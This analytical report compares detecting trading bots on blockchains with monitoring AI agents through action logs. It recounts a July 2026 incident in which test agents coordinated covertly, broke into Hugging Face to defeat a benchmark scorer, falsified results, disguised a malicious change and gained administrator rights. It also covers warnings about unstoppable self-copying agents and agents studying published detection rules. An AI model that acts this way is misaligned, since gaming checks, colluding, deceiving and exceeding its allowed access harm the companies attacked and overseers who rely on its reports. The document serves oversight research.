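Attacks that decline in one place don't always reappear in another. On Ethereum, sandwich profits fell sharply in 2025 by EigenPhi's estimates, and Heimbach and colleagues' daily count of public-mempool sandwiches had been dropping since late 2024. Little of the lost profit seems to have moved to private orders. The seven bots that specialise in them made only 622,358 dollars before fees in three years, less than 4 per cent of what Ethereum sandwiches had been earning in a single average month. Mancino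 and Rezzoli's higher, disputed count implies profits of about 147,000 dollars a month, still less than 1 per cent of that monthly average.

Most of that income from Ethereum sandwich attacks therefore disappeared, probably because fewer orders were publicly visible. The operators may have moved to other kinds of trading or other chains, but an outsider would have to link their addresses to find out.

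Arbitrum and Monad had no persistent sandwich bots. Arbitrum's result is more convincing because it covers three years. Arbitrum sends every order to a single sequencer, but so does Base, which had a few attacks, so that design alone doesn't explain Arbitrum's result. Monad handles pending orders much as Solana does, but it launched only in November 2025. Solana had been running for more than three years before the first sandwich that Heimbach and colleagues found there, so seven months without one on Monad is weak evidence that its protection works.

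## Telling whether an AI model is behind a bot

Researchers generally assume the bots they study are conventional programs. They can't confirm this from the log, so an outsider who suspects an AI model was involved has to look for indirect traces.

### Four ways to produce a trade

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes three stages of automation on blockchains. At first, bots followed fixed rules. Then AI models began to interpret data and suggest trades, while people or scripts still controlled execution. Most recently, AI agents have begun to sign transactions themselves. Someone reading the log also has to consider whether a model helped write the program, since that help can end before trading starts. Including human traders, there are four cases to distinguish.

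| What produces the trade | Trace it could leave | What else could leave the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Long daily gaps; round amounts | A program told to imitate a person |
| A fixed program | Trades at all hours; a very high number of them | Any other program |
| A program written with AI help | Fewer new contracts while AI coding services are down | An operator with nothing to release |
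| A program that consults a model while it trades | Slow reactions; trading that stops when an AI service fails; payments to such a service | Slow code; a cloud failure that affects both; a fixed program buying data |

AI help with writing a bot's code is the hardest kind to recognise from trades, because a program runs the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. Wu cites EVAGE, a system in which AI agents write trading strategies and test them on a copy of the chain. A bot built this way may no longer need a model by the time it makes its first real trade.

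### Separating people from programs

Most classifiers only try to tell people from software. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer, 2024) covers all 270 addresses that sent transactions in two Ethereum blocks in September 2022. Two people labelled each address independently, and a third decided the 31 cases where they disagreed. The final labels were 137 bots and 133 humans.

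The researchers then calculated 83 features for each address from about two weeks of history. One of them, "sleepiness", is the longest gap between transactions in each two-day period, averaged across the periods. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night will have a gap of at least eight hours in every period, while a bot may never pause for more than a few minutes. Sleepiness was among the five most influential features, along with how evenly an address spread its transactions over the day, two measures of how many it sent, and the highest gas price it paid.

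The best-performing classifier, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), correctly classified 83 per cent of addresses it had not seen in training. Calling every address a bot would have been correct for 51 per cent. But the test measures agreement with the labellers, who had themselves looked at summary statistics and graphs of each address's activity. The first two labellers agreed on 88.5 per cent of the addresses, so the classifier did nearly as well as another person might have.

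The definition of a bot is also very broad. An address counts as a bot if software has sent even one transaction from it without human oversight, so a person may have made some of the trades from a "bot" address.

*Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025) reports a higher figure on Solana. The researchers trained a classifier on the transaction frequency and volume of 96 human and 104 bot accounts. They then checked 97 accounts it had labelled human and 97 it had labelled bots, and found that 96.91 per cent of the labels were correct. The two teams chose their test accounts differently, so the gap doesn't show that bots are easier to spot on Solana. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) adds three features: how often transactions succeed, what they cost, and how many different tokens an address trades.

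All of these features are easy to fake. *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (2026) describes a growing number of bots that pose as ordinary users, for example to collect rewards meant for real users. Such a bot could pause for eight hours a night and trade in round amounts.

None of this identifies AI, and even a class named "ai_agent" may not. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) audited a class with that name and traced all 10,007 of its Ethereum addresses to existing labels. The largest groups included exchange routers and MEV bots. Membership in the class shows that an address fits a broad definition of automation, not that it uses an AI model.

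Websites provide much better evidence than blockchains. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguished six AI web agents, human visitors and ordinary crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy, using the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, and mouse and keyboard activity. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) tested 24 humans, 360 bots and 216 AI agents. One classifier labelled all 600 correctly, though another mistook 47 bots for agents. Both studies were small, controlled tests. A blockchain records none of the signals they used. All transactions in an Ethereum block share one timestamp, so the ledger doesn't show whether a bot took 50 milliseconds or five seconds to decide.

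*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) suggests watching for agentic "signatures" on transactions, but doesn't describe what one would look like.

### What happened when AI services failed

Wu tests whether traders behave differently when AI services go down, which doesn't require a signature. Ethereum traders don't cause outages at AI companies, so an outage works as a natural experiment.

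Wu collected 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026, mainly from official status pages. Of these, 3,085 were at companies that train AI models, and the rest were at cloud hosts, coding tools and other infrastructure. The main daily analysis uses only outages at Anthropic and OpenAI that affected developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours.

Wu identified 5,041,034 arbitrage, sandwich and liquidation transactions by 8,516 addresses. Adding the separate addresses that deployed the bots' private contracts brings the total to 8,997. Wu counted a contract as new trading software only if it later traded. More than 90% of the lasting contracts these addresses created were not for trading.

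The model for each day is

expected number of addresses releasing trading contracts = exp(a + b₀H₀ + b₁H₁ + b₂H₂ + b₃H₃ + weekday + month).

H₀ is the number of outage hours that day, H₁ the number the day before, and so on. The last two terms allow for regular differences between weekdays and between months. The same-day effect of an eight-hour outage is exp(8b₀) = 0.67, or a fall of about 5 per cent for each hour. For an outage of about 3.6 hours, the average at the two companies, the model implies a fall of only about a sixth.

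Wu measured live trading by comparing the hours of each outage with the same hours on the preceding days, and separately with the same weekday in earlier weeks. The last three rows below use the comparison with the preceding days.

| Outcome on Ethereum | Ratio to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses releasing trading contracts, day of an eight-hour outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
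| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |
| Addresses releasing any lasting contract, day of the outage | 0.94 | 0.84–1.05 |
| Arbitrages during outages | 0.95 | 0.88–1.04 |
| Sandwich transactions during outages | 0.98 | 0.92–1.03 |
| Liquidations during outages | 0.25 | 0.11–0.61 |

Wu concludes that these operators use AI to write and test their software but not to run it. In Wu's account, an outage during final testing delays that day's release, an outage during earlier work delays the release due two days later, and the backlog clears on the third day. The intervals are too wide to confirm that sequence.

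The comparison with other contracts is the best evidence for the first half of the conclusion. If a holiday or a general internet failure had kept operators from working, they should have released fewer contracts of every kind. Allowing for cloud outages also leaves the fall almost unchanged, at 0.66. But the difference between trading contracts and all lasting contracts is only just statistically significant (ratio 0.72, interval 0.51 to 1.00). The comparison also doesn't explain why an AI outage would delay trading software but not other contracts, which people can also write with AI. Without the separate deployers, the same-day ratio for the 8,516 trading addresses is 0.73, and the interval just includes no change.

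The result also depends on which outages Wu counts. In an hourly analysis, new trading contracts fell to 0.68 times the usual rate during OpenAI outages, but the ratio was 0.96 across outages at all 17 model companies, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.38. Many of those companies may have few customers among Ethereum traders, which would dilute the effect.

Wu sees the same pattern on Base, but the evidence there is weaker. Operators on Base created fewer contracts during OpenAI outages (a ratio of 0.76), but that figure covers contracts of every kind, and the same measure did not clearly fall on Ethereum. The number of operators releasing trading contracts on Base hardly changed during the outages (0.98). That ratio did not fall to 0.88 until two days after an eight-hour outage.

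Live arbitrage on Base also fell slightly during OpenAI outages, to 0.95 of its usual level (interval 0.91 to 0.99), while swaps in general stayed at 0.99. Wu emphasises the figure for all companies' outages, which is 1.00. The 5 per cent dip could easily be chance among so many estimates, but it is also consistent with a few bots consulting a model.

Wu draws no conclusion about the large fall in liquidations. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in one comparison they were already low in some of the hours before the outages began.

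Wu's data on market entry are less direct evidence of AI's role. The number of arbitrage addresses multiplied, while the number of addresses making sandwich attacks fell from 207 in the last quarter of 2024 to 133 in the third quarter of 2026. Wu's explanation is that AI can't provide the early view of orders that a sandwich attack requires. But sandwich attacks would have declined anyway as orders moved out of the public mempool.

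### Why the result identifies no single address

Wu counts 2,709 new trading contracts on Ethereum over 650 days, or about four a day. A fall of a third therefore means one or two fewer contracts a day. Nobody can tell which operators would have released the missing contracts, because the chain doesn't record who subscribes to which AI service or who switched to another one during an outage.

Even an operator that depended completely on an AI service would be hard to recognise. Suppose it releases a contract on one day in 30, at random, but never on a day when the service fails. An outage day without a release is only 30/29 times as likely for this operator as for one that releases equally often but uses no AI. It would take nearly 90 such days to raise the odds of dependence twentyfold.

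A bot that consults a model while trading would be easier to test. If it made hundreds of trades a day, stopped at the start of every outage at one AI provider and resumed when the service returned, coincidence would soon be an implausible explanation. Wu looked at total trading and did not test individual bots this way. An operator could hide the pattern by keeping a second provider in reserve or running a model on its own machines.

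### Where a model is too slow

Wu also gives a technical reason to doubt that these bots consult a model before each trade. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds and Base every two, and the winning bots evaluate the market and submit their trades within milliseconds. A call to a language model in the cloud takes several seconds, by which time a faster bot will have taken the trade. Wu therefore argues that any live role for AI is limited to background monitoring and to settings that the bot applies locally.

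This argument is convincing for arbitrage and sandwich attacks, where being second usually earns nothing. It doesn't rule out small machine-learning models that run on the operator's own computer and answer in milliseconds. It also doesn't apply to strategies where a few seconds make little difference, such as moving savings between lending services or betting on an election months away. A trade that stays profitable for an hour leaves time for hundreds of model calls.

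Wu found that live trading continued, but the study covers only arbitrage, sandwiches and liquidations, so it can't show whether bots with slower strategies use an AI model. Even a liquidation bot could use a model hours ahead to choose which borrowers to watch, then use ordinary code to compete for the liquidation.

### Agents with their own wallets

Some AI agents hold wallets, and outsiders know about them mainly because people have publicised them. Marino and Juels describe AgentKit, from the exchange Coinbase, and ElizaOS, an open-source framework, both of which let an agent manage a wallet and deploy contracts. Among the accidents they list, an agent called AIxbt sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had secretly given it commands, and another, Lobstar Wilde, sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Both would look like ordinary transfers on the ledger.

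There is no reliable count of such agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions "dozens" of trading agents in production and almost no formal analysis of their security or failures. Far more addresses are registered as agents. ERC-8004, a standard for on-chain agent registries, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By 13 May there were 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

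Each registration creates a token with an identification number and an owner. According to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), the token can also point to a file stored elsewhere that describes the agent. The file lists the agent's services, and the registry can record a wallet for the agent's payments.

Only 3 per cent of registrations on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. These were roughly 12,000 agents, or 7 per cent of the total, and declaring a service does not guarantee that it works. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created nearly half of the registrations. Two thirds of the agents with usable descriptions advertised trading or similar financial services, but most of those came from two templates on BNB Smart Chain.

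Registration doesn't prove that an AI model is behind a bot. A person or the operator of a fixed program can register, and an AI agent can trade without registering. The owner's signature also doesn't show whether the agent or a human approves the transactions. Xiong and colleagues note that the agents' work happens off-chain, so they had to rely on the agents' self-reported activities.

The standard includes a second registry for customer feedback, but that is easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

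v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that to zero. The contract accepts such values, and leaving feedback typically cost less than six cents. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as probably belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts.

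Payments don't show whether an AI model is behind a bot either. x402 is a standard that lets software pay for web services with tokens. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that constant, regular activity is normally a warning sign of fake demand, but genuine AI customers behave that way too. The study therefore labels a payment fictitious only if the money provably stays with one wallet or inside a closed group, and it never certifies any payment as genuine.

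A third ERC-8004 registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running in May. Such checks could use secure hardware that certifies which code it ran. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that the certificate means little to someone who can't inspect the code. An operator who wanted to prove that a model was involved might be able to do so with these checks, but the operator of an undeclared agent would not take part.

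### The IC3 warning

Allen and colleagues wrote their survey for IC3, a research consortium on cryptocurrencies and smart contracts, which first published it in June 2026. They warn of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which nobody can shut down and which may control crypto wallets and social media accounts. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restrictions and copy itself.

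The survey cites experiments in which AI models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. According to the survey, models could not yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, because those in another study could do many of the steps but struggled with identity checks. Those tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about what current agents can do.

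Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could detect and stop such an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene. One partial remedy is for issuers to freeze the dollar tokens, such as USDC and USDT, that most x402 payments use. But an issuer would need to know which address to freeze, and the agent could switch to ether.

Finding the address might not lead to anyone who controls the agent. Allen and colleagues think it is unclear whom financial regulation would apply to if no human directs the agent's transactions. The source of the agent's first funds may still be a clue.

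## What the evidence implies for monitoring AI agents

The step from trading bots to AI agents needs an argument of its own, and a plausible version goes like this:

1. A blockchain's action log is more complete, harder to alter and more open than the logs that outsiders get of AI agents.
2. Even so, outsiders recognise known patterns far better than they establish collusion or deception.
3. AI agents act in less standardised ways than trading bots, and they can adapt.
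4. So action logs alone will not let outsiders establish collusion or deception by AI agents.

If outsiders can't detect collusion and deception from a blockchain's log, we can conclude that they would also fail with another log only if the blockchain's log is better for detecting those behaviors in particular.

### Testing the premises

Two of the three comparisons in Premise 1 are easy to accept. Anyone can read a chain, while the public doesn't usually see the logs of an AI company's agents. Everyone running a chain would notice a change to an old block, but a company could edit its own logs without outsiders knowing.

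The claim about completeness is more doubtful. A blockchain doesn't record the operators' messages or the reasons for their trades. An AI agent usually produces a transcript of the model's written reasoning, the commands it issues and their results. An outsider who obtains transcripts may therefore have better evidence of collusion than blockchain researchers normally get. Premise 1 is true for the general public but not for every outsider who gets access from a company.

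Premise 2 fits the evidence on trading bots, though nobody has measured the gap. Even sandwich detectors can't be checked against a complete set of confirmed attacks, and on some chains most of what a simple rule flagged was probably coincidence. The premise is well supported if "establish" means proving a case in court, but some traps are already counterexamples if it means justifying an investigation. For example, if only a token's creator can sell it, deception is very likely, which is reason enough to warn buyers but may not be enough to convict anyone.

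On premise 3, Gong contrasts rule-bound trading bots with AI agents, which interpret instructions, choose their own tools and might decide halfway through a job to buy another dataset. A sandwich attack has to move a pool's price, so a monitor can look for it with a fixed rule. No similar constraint limits how an agent might mislead someone.

The ability to adapt is less distinctive of AI agents, because Solana's sandwich bots also changed their attacks, though over months. AI agents may change faster, but many can be copies of one model, which makes their behaviour more alike.

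### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about AI agents comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

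OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some began leaving messages for one another there.

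METR worked from two records. The first came from a copy of the store that OpenAI made on 20 July. OpenAI gave METR the 1.2 million entries that carried the agents' usual marker for a message. Most were fragments of files, and METR pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second record was about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning.

The messages are an action log, since they show what the agents wrote but not why. They were enough to prove that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. They don't reliably show who wrote what, because an agent could post under any name. METR therefore searched the transcripts for the commands used to write the messages. From a random sample of 100, it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents took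 part, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The names on the board were pseudonyms and, like blockchain addresses, were hard to match to individual agents. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. It also mistook "PHASEONE" for a project stage, and learned only on its third visit that this was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others. By then OpenAI had provided a much fuller set of transcripts, which let METR trace almost any message to its author.

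Unlike a blockchain, the message board also recorded what the parties wrote to each other. It held thousands of requests and assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the agent PHASEONE. The biggest exception to the argument's conclusion is therefore that an action log that includes agents' messages can establish explicit coordination, even if it doesn't include their reasoning.

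The definition of collusion used for trading bots is too narrow here. It excludes this case because one company ran all the agents, but OpenAI had meant them to work separately, so contact between two copies of one model still mattered.

Agents that act independently can still appear to copy each other. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, and about five hours later another agent did the same. In its reasoning, the second agent described the mailbox as a departure from the existing convention, and METR believes the two agents had the idea independently. The board was cluttered, and two copies of a model may well find the same solution.

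The agents also adapted quickly. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July and started new experiments the next day. Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of 8 July. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. A detection rule based on the previous day's activity would have been little help.

### How METR inferred the motives

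According to The Decoder, OpenAI first described the break-in at a site that might hold the answers to a test as an attempt to steal those answers. METR instead thought the main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They attacked Hugging Face partly to get around this check. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they calculated and passed. Someone who saw only the requests arriving at Hugging Face could not have discovered the agents' false belief, but their messages contain signs of it and their reasoning explains it.

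METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each one gave.

| Reason in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
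| Resetting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so we can't tell from these counts which reason mattered more. The model also assigned each agent a primary motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might look for those records to learn about the scorer. METR also didn't have time to check the labels in detail. Its account of the motives is probably right, but the percentages are rough.

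Written reasoning may also differ from what drives a model's behaviour. In this case it seems fairly candid, because agents repeatedly wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on. OpenAI also tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, which should make them less likely to disguise it. Recent evaluations generally find that monitors that read a model's reasoning catch more misbehaviour than those that see only its actions.

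Some deception could be detected without reading the agent's reasoning. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Anyone with access to both the description and the code could see that the description was false. AI agents write far more than trading bots do, which gives outsiders more claims to check. This weakens the argument's conclusion for deception by false statement, but less so for deception by silence, which leaves no claim to compare with the facts.

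### What developers have that outsiders lack

One objection is that AI developers don't depend on action logs. They may have records of an agent's reasoning, know which customer is running it, and be able to run it again. The conclusion still holds for outsiders who have only action logs, but it matters less if developers investigate and report honestly, because outsiders then have less need to work everything out for themselves.

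Knowing the customer would make address clustering much less necessary, although an account can be stolen or registered to a front. If someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines, its developer may have no logs or customer account, and no way to know the agent exists.

Rerunning an agent with and without a message can show whether the message affected its behaviour. Suppose an agent joins an attack in 60 of 100 runs when it receives a message from another agent, and in 20 of 100 runs when it doesn't. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 28 to 52, so the message clearly had an effect. Blockchain researchers can seldom run this test because they seldom have a copy of the trading bot.

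METR couldn't do it with the main model in the Hugging Face attack either. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident. Even with the model available, recreating a network of 1,200 agents reacting to one another would be difficult. The objection is therefore strong only where developers keep good records and a working copy of the model.

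### Agents that nobody selects for profit

Trading bots are an extreme case. An operator will usually switch off a bot that loses money, so the bots still running tend to be good at taking money from others. Most AI agents do jobs such as writing code or answering customers, and nobody selects them for exploiting anyone. Evidence from bots may therefore lead us to overestimate how often AI agents will conceal what they do.

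The July incident partly supports this. In its searches, METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. But these agents attacked another company even though they had no profit motive. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score. The objection weakens premise 3 for agents doing ordinary work, but not for agents under strong pressure to reach a target.

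If misconduct is rare, false alarms can also outnumber real cases, as they probably did with sandwiches on Base. Suppose a detection rule catches 90 per cent of colluding agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If one agent in 100 colludes, about 48 per cent of flagged agents are colluding, but if one in 10,000 colludes, that share falls below 1 per cent. If most agents behaved well, total harm would be lower, but a flag from an action log would also be weaker evidence against any one agent.

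### AI that reads the logs

Earlier analysts had to search for a few chosen patterns because nobody could read millions of records. AI models now can, within limits. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 for each transcript, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the units of text a model processes). It judged that the same investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

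The analysis was often unreliable. One AI analyst missed a lot of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The one that summarised the false "diagnostics" description did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR also couldn't rule out that its analysts had lied. They were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

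Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, so this objection will probably grow stronger. It applies mainly to premise 2, where some past failures may have been due to a lack of labour. An AI reader could compare thousands of contracts or notice a pattern nobody had thought to look for. But it can't recover a message the log never contained, or tell which of two identical actions was meant to deceive.

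### Who may read the logs

Anyone can download a blockchain and publish an analysis of it, even one that embarrasses its users. Researchers who want to study AI agents need access from the developer, who also has a say in what they publish.

In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without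 an Anthropic veto. However, Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is longer but also limited in scope.

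| Record | Who may read it | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| A public blockchain | Anyone | None |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, four-month pilot | Six Apollo Research staff | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

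An internal model, not intended for release, was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce discovered similar behaviour in such a model, its agreement would keep the result out of its public report, and the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Yet internal models may need outside scrutiny most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

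Redactions also limit what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original the way they can check a claim about a transaction against the blockchain.

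Assessors also depend on the company's goodwill. METR writes that it was aware it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it means the public learns of some problems late.

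Despite these limits, the assessors have evidence about intent that no blockchain researcher can see, though an open log lets more people check a finding. With fewer than 1,300 transcripts and six days, METR learned more about why those agents acted than years of public data have shown about most sandwich bots.

### Logs that an agent can affect

A trading bot can add transactions to a chain but can't rewrite old ones. The records of the July incident were less secure. Agents had falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test in which the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But METR's search overlooked at least one known falsification, so it probably missed others.

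Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but METR saw no attempt succeed. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the record in any important way but can't rule it out. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been resetting.

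A company could copy one of a blockchain's protections by regularly publishing a hash of its logs. The hash would reveal nothing about their contents, but an assessor who later received the logs could recompute it and confirm that nobody had changed them since the company published it. The check wouldn't show that the logs were accurate or complete when the company saved them, so it would miss a result that an agent had already falsified or an hour that was already missing.

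### What could carry over from blockchains

The study of trading bots was easier because most token contracts record transfers in a common event format. AI transcripts have no such standard. METR's transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR had to estimate the times and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Gong lists the information a market would need about an agent's transaction, including who authorised it, what limits applied, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the agent received the service. A shared format with those fields would let one program read logs from many companies.

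A record is also more reliable when the agent being monitored doesn't write it. When a trader sends a well-known token, the token's contract records the transfer, so the trader can't misstate it. A bank or an email service could likewise keep its own record of each request from an AI agent. The agent would find that record harder to affect than one kept on the machine where the agent runs.

Persistent identifiers would deal with the problem that address clustering tries to solve. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines identifiers for agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses ways to attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself, its user or somebody else. Attribution needs to keep these levels separate, because a company needs to respond differently depending on whether two incidents involved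 the same running copy, the same model or the same customer.

An identifier can prove that an agent is the same one as before without revealing a name. *Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that gives each agent a verifiable identifier without a central authority. The July agents improvised something similar. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But a signature helps only if somebody checks it, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Registration alone proves little, since blockchain agent registries contain thousands of empty entries. Operators with something to hide can also take a new identifier or do without one, unless banks, websites and other services refuse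 to deal with agents that have none.

Blockchain researchers could find weaknesses in one another's detection rules because the code was published. Developers could allow similar checks without opening their logs by running an outsider's program on them and releasing the counts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that repeatable tests matter alongside access. The drawback is that agents can also read published rules and try to get around them. The July agents took their idea of the scorer from a published paper and tried to defeat the scorer, much as a Solana validator might study Jito's threshold. Publishing a rule's general method and error rates, but not its exact settings, would reveal less to agents but also allow less scrutiny.

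Detectors also need a baseline of normal activity. METR used one when several agents went silent during a risky experiment on their own systems. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, while no more than four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. That makes it more likely that the experiment was the cause, though METR didn't confirm it. METR couldn't compare the agents that had used the message board with the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, because it had transcripts only from agents that had used the board. The shared store wouldn't have shown normal use either. Besides the messages, it held about 18.8 million entries, and METR estimates that more than 90 per cent of those related to cheating. A useful baseline has to come from a period or a group of agents that the misconduct hasn't affected.

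Planted test cases could provide the ground truth that blockchain researchers mostly lack. If a tester hides 50 staged examples of collusion in a company's logs and a monitor finds 45, the monitor's estimated recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 78 to 97 per cent. If the monitor also finds 180 real cases, the true number is probably around 200. This assumes that real cases are as easy to find as staged ones, which is doubtful because testers can stage only what they have thought of. Planted cases would still give developers something to measure, and they are easier to arrange for AI agents than for trading bots because the developer already controls the agents and the logs.

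### The cost of open logs

Making AI agents' logs as public as a blockchain would seriously harm privacy. A swap reveals an address and some amounts, and Romandini and colleagues note that even this transparency raises privacy concerns. An AI agent's transcript may contain its user's emails, medical questions, passwords or unpublished work. Removing the user's name wouldn't be enough, because the contents often identify the person. If the log were also permanent, nobody could remove it after publishing it by mistake.

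Open logs also help attackers, just as Ethereum's public mempool helped sandwich bots. Open logs of AI agents would show attackers which services an agent uses, how much it is allowed to spend and which instructions it tends to follow.

Other AI agents might read an open archive of test transcripts. The July agents were looking for records of earlier attempts at the same kind of test, and the agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". An open archive would have given it that material without a break-in.

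An AI company can show some readers more of its records than others, which is hard to do on a blockchain. It could publish counts of incidents and hashes of its logs, give researchers samples with personal details removed, and let assessors read the full transcripts. The public would still have to trust the assessors about any records the public couldn't see. That trust would be easier to justify if several assessors, chosen by someone other than the company, could examine the same records and publish their disagreements.
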